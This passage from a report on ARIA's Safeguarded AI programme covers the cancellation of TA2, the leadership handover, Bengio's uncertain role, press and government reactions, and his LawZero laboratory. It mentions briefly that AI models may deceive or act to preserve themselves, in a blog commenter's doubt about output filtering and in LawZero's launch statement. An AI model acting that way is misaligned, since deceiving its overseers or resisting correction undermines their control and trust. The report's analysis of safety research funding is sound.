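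ARIA dropped the second phase, again because of the speed of AI progress. TA3 was supposed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a safer channel than a general chatbot. This plan assumed that companies might keep their most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA concluded that the assumption had proved false and redirected TA3 to cybersecurity. Within about 18 months of Bengio's appointment, it had cancelled one of his two areas and changed the purpose of the other.

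Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in early 2026 and became its Technical Advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as a normal rotation. Programme Directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and Dalrymple had served almost three. Ammann had worked on the programme from the start and had taken part in the decision to stop TA2, so the new direction did not depend on the change of director.

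In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, in which ARIA states that "we cancelled TA2". Besides the pace of AI, ARIA gave a second reason for the new direction. It now thought countries were less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so it would work on making society more resilient instead. Wider international cooperation had been one of Bengio's reasons for joining.

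The new thesis also moves away from his methods. It still allows for uncertainty about the world, and a specification can still limit the probability of harm. But its examples of evidence for safety are all proofs or similar mathematical objects that a computer can check, and do not include the estimates ARIA added in 2024. Bengio's name does not appear, though the reading list includes the Guaranteed Safe AI position paper he co-wrote, listed under "D. Dalrymple et al."

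ARIA then gave the label TA2 to applications, starting with cybersecurity. In September 2026 ARIA was advertising rolling funding for this work on its *Funded projects* page, and by November it was backing eight projects with £22m. The projects test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

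The new TA2 builds on HACMS, a DARPA programme which showed that software with formal proofs could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of work, which grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA hopes AI will remove that obstacle. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive after the cancellation, and the new direction is much closer to her earlier work than to Bengio's.

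### Whether Bengio still holds the role

In November 2026 ARIA's programme page listed four people in the team that supports Ammann, but not Bengio. The list included Dalrymple as Technical Advisor, so advisers could appear on it. Bengio's absence suggests that he was no longer active in the programme, but he had always been an outside adviser and ARIA may not count him as part of the core team.

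ARIA's April 2025 funding call was the last of its TA2 calls to describe a task for Bengio. The last date attached to that task was 17 August 2025, the deadline for late proposals. ARIA did not announce his departure in the interview about the cancellation, the article on the handover or the new thesis. The appointment had no published end date. He may have resigned, the role may have ended with TA2, or he may still hold the title with little to do.

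## Outside reactions and Bengio's own laboratory

Bengio's appointment drew press attention to Safeguarded AI, but there is little evidence that it improved the programme's standing with researchers, funders or governments. Ten months later he launched LawZero, his own laboratory in Montreal, which had much in common with the organisation ARIA hoped to create in Britain.

### Press coverage before and after the appointment

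Coverage of the programme's launch concentrated on ARIA and Dalrymple. TNW's news story *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (11 April 2024) called the programme Dalrymple's "brainchild" and quoted him at length. Dalrymple was already comparing his plan with HACMS, the DARPA project that ARIA would build on two years later. The story also noted that some politicians had questioned ARIA's budget and that success would greatly help the agency.

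Near the end of its article, TNW described Bengio as a Turing Award winner who had endorsed the approach behind the plan. It quoted a 2023 blog post in which he wrote that current ways of training the most capable AI systems give no quantitative safety guarantees. The quotation describes the problem but does not commit him to Dalrymple's solution. Still, the journalist was using Bengio's name to vouch for the programme four months before he joined it.

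In August 2024, press coverage of the programme began to put Bengio's name first. The headline of Leonard's story in Computing began "AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio", and the first sentence mentioned his Turing Award before ARIA. MIT Technology Review interviewed both him and Dalrymple. Stories about appointments nearly always begin with the person appointed, so the change partly reflects the kind of news it was. A handful of articles also cannot show how much coverage the programme would have had without him.

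ARIA also used Bengio's name in its publicity. In December 2024 it was still welcoming him on the programme's web page. By November 2026 his name no longer appeared there, and the only press article featured on the page was a Quanta Magazine piece about category theory, the abstract study of how mathematical structures relate and combine.

Press attention is weak evidence of reputation, because editors put famous names in headlines to attract readers. Those readers may have formed a better opinion of Safeguarded AI, a worse one or none.

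### Researchers and governments

Better evidence would come from people with something at stake, such as a research group that applied or a funder that added money because Bengio was involved. No grant holder, minister, parliamentary committee or outside funder appears to have said publicly that his role was a reason to trust the programme.

One group of grant holders had good reasons for its project that did not depend on who advised the programme. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced ARIA funding for two of its professors, Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster, to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The team wanted to give electricity grid operators enough confidence to adopt the method, which could help Britain use more clean power and lower energy bills.

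The number of applications also would not show whether Bengio's appointment increased interest in the programme. Neither TA2 nor TA3 had a funding round before the appointment for comparison, so nobody could separate his effect from that of the money.

The mathematician John Baez discussed the programme in detail on a group blog without mentioning Bengio, and no one mentioned him in the comments either. The post, *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), was about a meeting in Bristol in August 2025, where 50 category theorists and software engineers worked on Safeguarded AI. Baez named Dalrymple as the director and described the project as a mathematical box for a powerful genie.

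The meeting dealt with TA1, which was not one of his two main areas, so his absence is not surprising and the post is poor evidence that he was inactive. The post does show that specialists could argue about whether the programme was worth joining without considering who its Scientific Director was.

Baez had decided to stay out of the programme and was watching with "profoundly mixed emotions". He was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety, since they might otherwise help make AI more powerful. But they could also avoid AI altogether and work on measures of biodiversity or models of epidemics, as he was doing. However, mathematics he had developed, which his team used to model epidemics, had helped inspire a theory that seemed likely to play a large part in ARIA's project.

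Matteo Capucci, who was working on the programme, replied that it was really a new generation of control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as power grids. He accepted that others could misuse the results but expected them to do more good than harm. Another commenter doubted that filtering a neural network's output would be enough, because the network might be deceptive. This commenter wanted a theory of what happens inside the network.

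Governments did value Bengio's name, but for other projects. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) joined a British project, separate from ARIA's programme, to fund research on AI alignment. The government advertised the project's "world-class advisory board" and listed Bengio first among its members. A similar official endorsement might have shown his value to Safeguarded AI, had a government given one to that programme.

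British legislators also treated him as an authority on AI risk in general. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones cited him among the researchers who had warned that advanced AI may be hard to control. The following month, according to Westminster Brief, another member drew on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, to ask whether the government should set up a commission.

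The grant closest in subject to ARIA's programme came from Schmidt Sciences and funded Bengio's own research, not the programme itself. Schmidt Sciences' *Yoshua Bengio* describes his project on quantitative safety guardrails, which is part of the foundation's work on trustworthy AI.

Even a clear rise in the programme's reputation would be weak evidence of the quality of its research. Bengio became famous for his work on training neural networks, and his prizes don't show whether people can write accurate world models and prove things about them. A well-known adviser might attract better researchers, who might then do better work. But the test of the work would be something like whether a gatekeeper could run part of a power grid more safely and cheaply than the present system does.

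Events outside the programme also affect ARIA's reputation. In September 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, announced that he would step down after taking a role at the AI company Anthropic. The head of the Commons science committee had called the role a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The minister responsible for ARIA, McDonald (2026), set out safeguards for Clifford's remaining two months. The dispute had nothing to do with Bengio.

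### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, between the two phases of the TA2 competition. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) described itself as a non-profit that would develop safe-by-design AI systems. It cited evidence that the leading AI models were beginning to deceive people and act to preserve themselves. LawZero began at Mila, which became its operating partner.

The statement does not mention ARIA. Bengio traced LawZero to the new direction his research took in 2023, before ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, so there is no good reason to count it as a result of the appointment. He became LawZero's President and Scientific Director. He also held the title of Scientific Director at ARIA and had previously held it at Mila. In articles from mid-2025 onwards, "Scientific Director" will often refer to his post at LawZero.

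LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes one planned use, which is to block harmful actions by AI agents. ARIA's gatekeeper was meant to do much the same.

The laboratory started with 15 staff and about US$30m in donations, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In August 2025 LawZero announced a further grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

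In February 2026 Canadian and German ministers discussed working with LawZero, and their joint declaration identified its research as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September the two countries promised the laboratory C$300m, although LawZero's website says "up to" C$300m, so the final sum could be smaller. The full amount would be more than twice the budget of Safeguarded AI.

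BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. The funding is much stronger evidence of trust in Bengio than any headline about ARIA, though his reputation was not the only reason for it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, justified the investment as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity.

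Large public grants also complicate LawZero's claim at its launch that its non-profit form would protect it from both market and government pressures. On its website, LawZero now thanks its "government partners" and claims protection only from market pressures.

Be Giant's enthusiastic November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Under the original timetable for Safeguarded AI, the TA3 teams would have delivered products or pilot projects by the end of that year.

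### LawZero and the organisation ARIA wanted

| | ARIA's planned TA2 organisation | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit | Non-profit |
| Location | United Kingdom | Montreal, with a planned office in Berlin |
| Main task | Use powerful AI inside a secure facility to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees | Build an AI system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own |
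| Intended uses | Mainly critical infrastructure | Oversight of AI agents, scientific research |
| Starting money | £18m from ARIA and at least £3.6m from others, for two years | About US$30m from donors, for about 18 months |
| Result | ARIA cancelled the competition in 2025 | LawZero plans its first products for 2027 |

The two would have started with similar sums. At mid-2025 exchange rates, ARIA's £18m and the required £3.6m came to about US$29m.

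Both plans also used a board to protect a public mission. ARIA wanted to see the board's rules before it awarded the main grant, whereas LawZero started work before announcing its board in January 2026. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs LawZero's board, and the other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the head of Mila.

The clearest difference is location. LawZero could not have run TA2 from Montreal, because ARIA insisted on a British host. Foreign applicants, including LawZero, could still have competed by setting up a British non-profit. The Phase 2 call allowed an existing organisation to share its name, staff and money with such an affiliate, provided the two had separate boards and legal structures.

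### The question of divided interests

In the summer of 2025, ARIA was offering Bengio's advice to teams that hoped to found a safety laboratory while he was launching his own. The two projects could have competed for machine-learning researchers. They could also have competed for donors, since TA2 applicants had to find outside money and relatively few philanthropists pay for this kind of research. In meetings with the teams, Bengio might also have heard unpublished ideas useful to his own laboratory.

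There are good answers to these concerns. Bengio's research agenda was public, and ARIA chose him because of it. An adviser with no work of his own in the field would have had fewer conflicts of interest but also much less to offer. LawZero is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders to benefit from such information. ARIA also asked applicants how the new organisation would cooperate with foreign organisations that had compatible missions, and LawZero would have been an obvious partner.

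ARIA also required Programme Directors and all other reviewers to withdraw, before the review of Phase 2 proposals began, from decisions about any party with which they had "a real or perceived conflict". If Bengio had been a reviewer and LawZero an applicant, he would have had to withdraw from the decision on its proposal. The rule did not cover general advice to teams, but ARIA's wider policy on disclosing conflicts still applied.

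No published source shows that LawZero applied for TA2 money, that Bengio reviewed any proposals, or that he stepped aside from a decision. Without the names of the applicants and reviewers, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule ever applied to him. The lack of a record is not evidence that he did anything improper.
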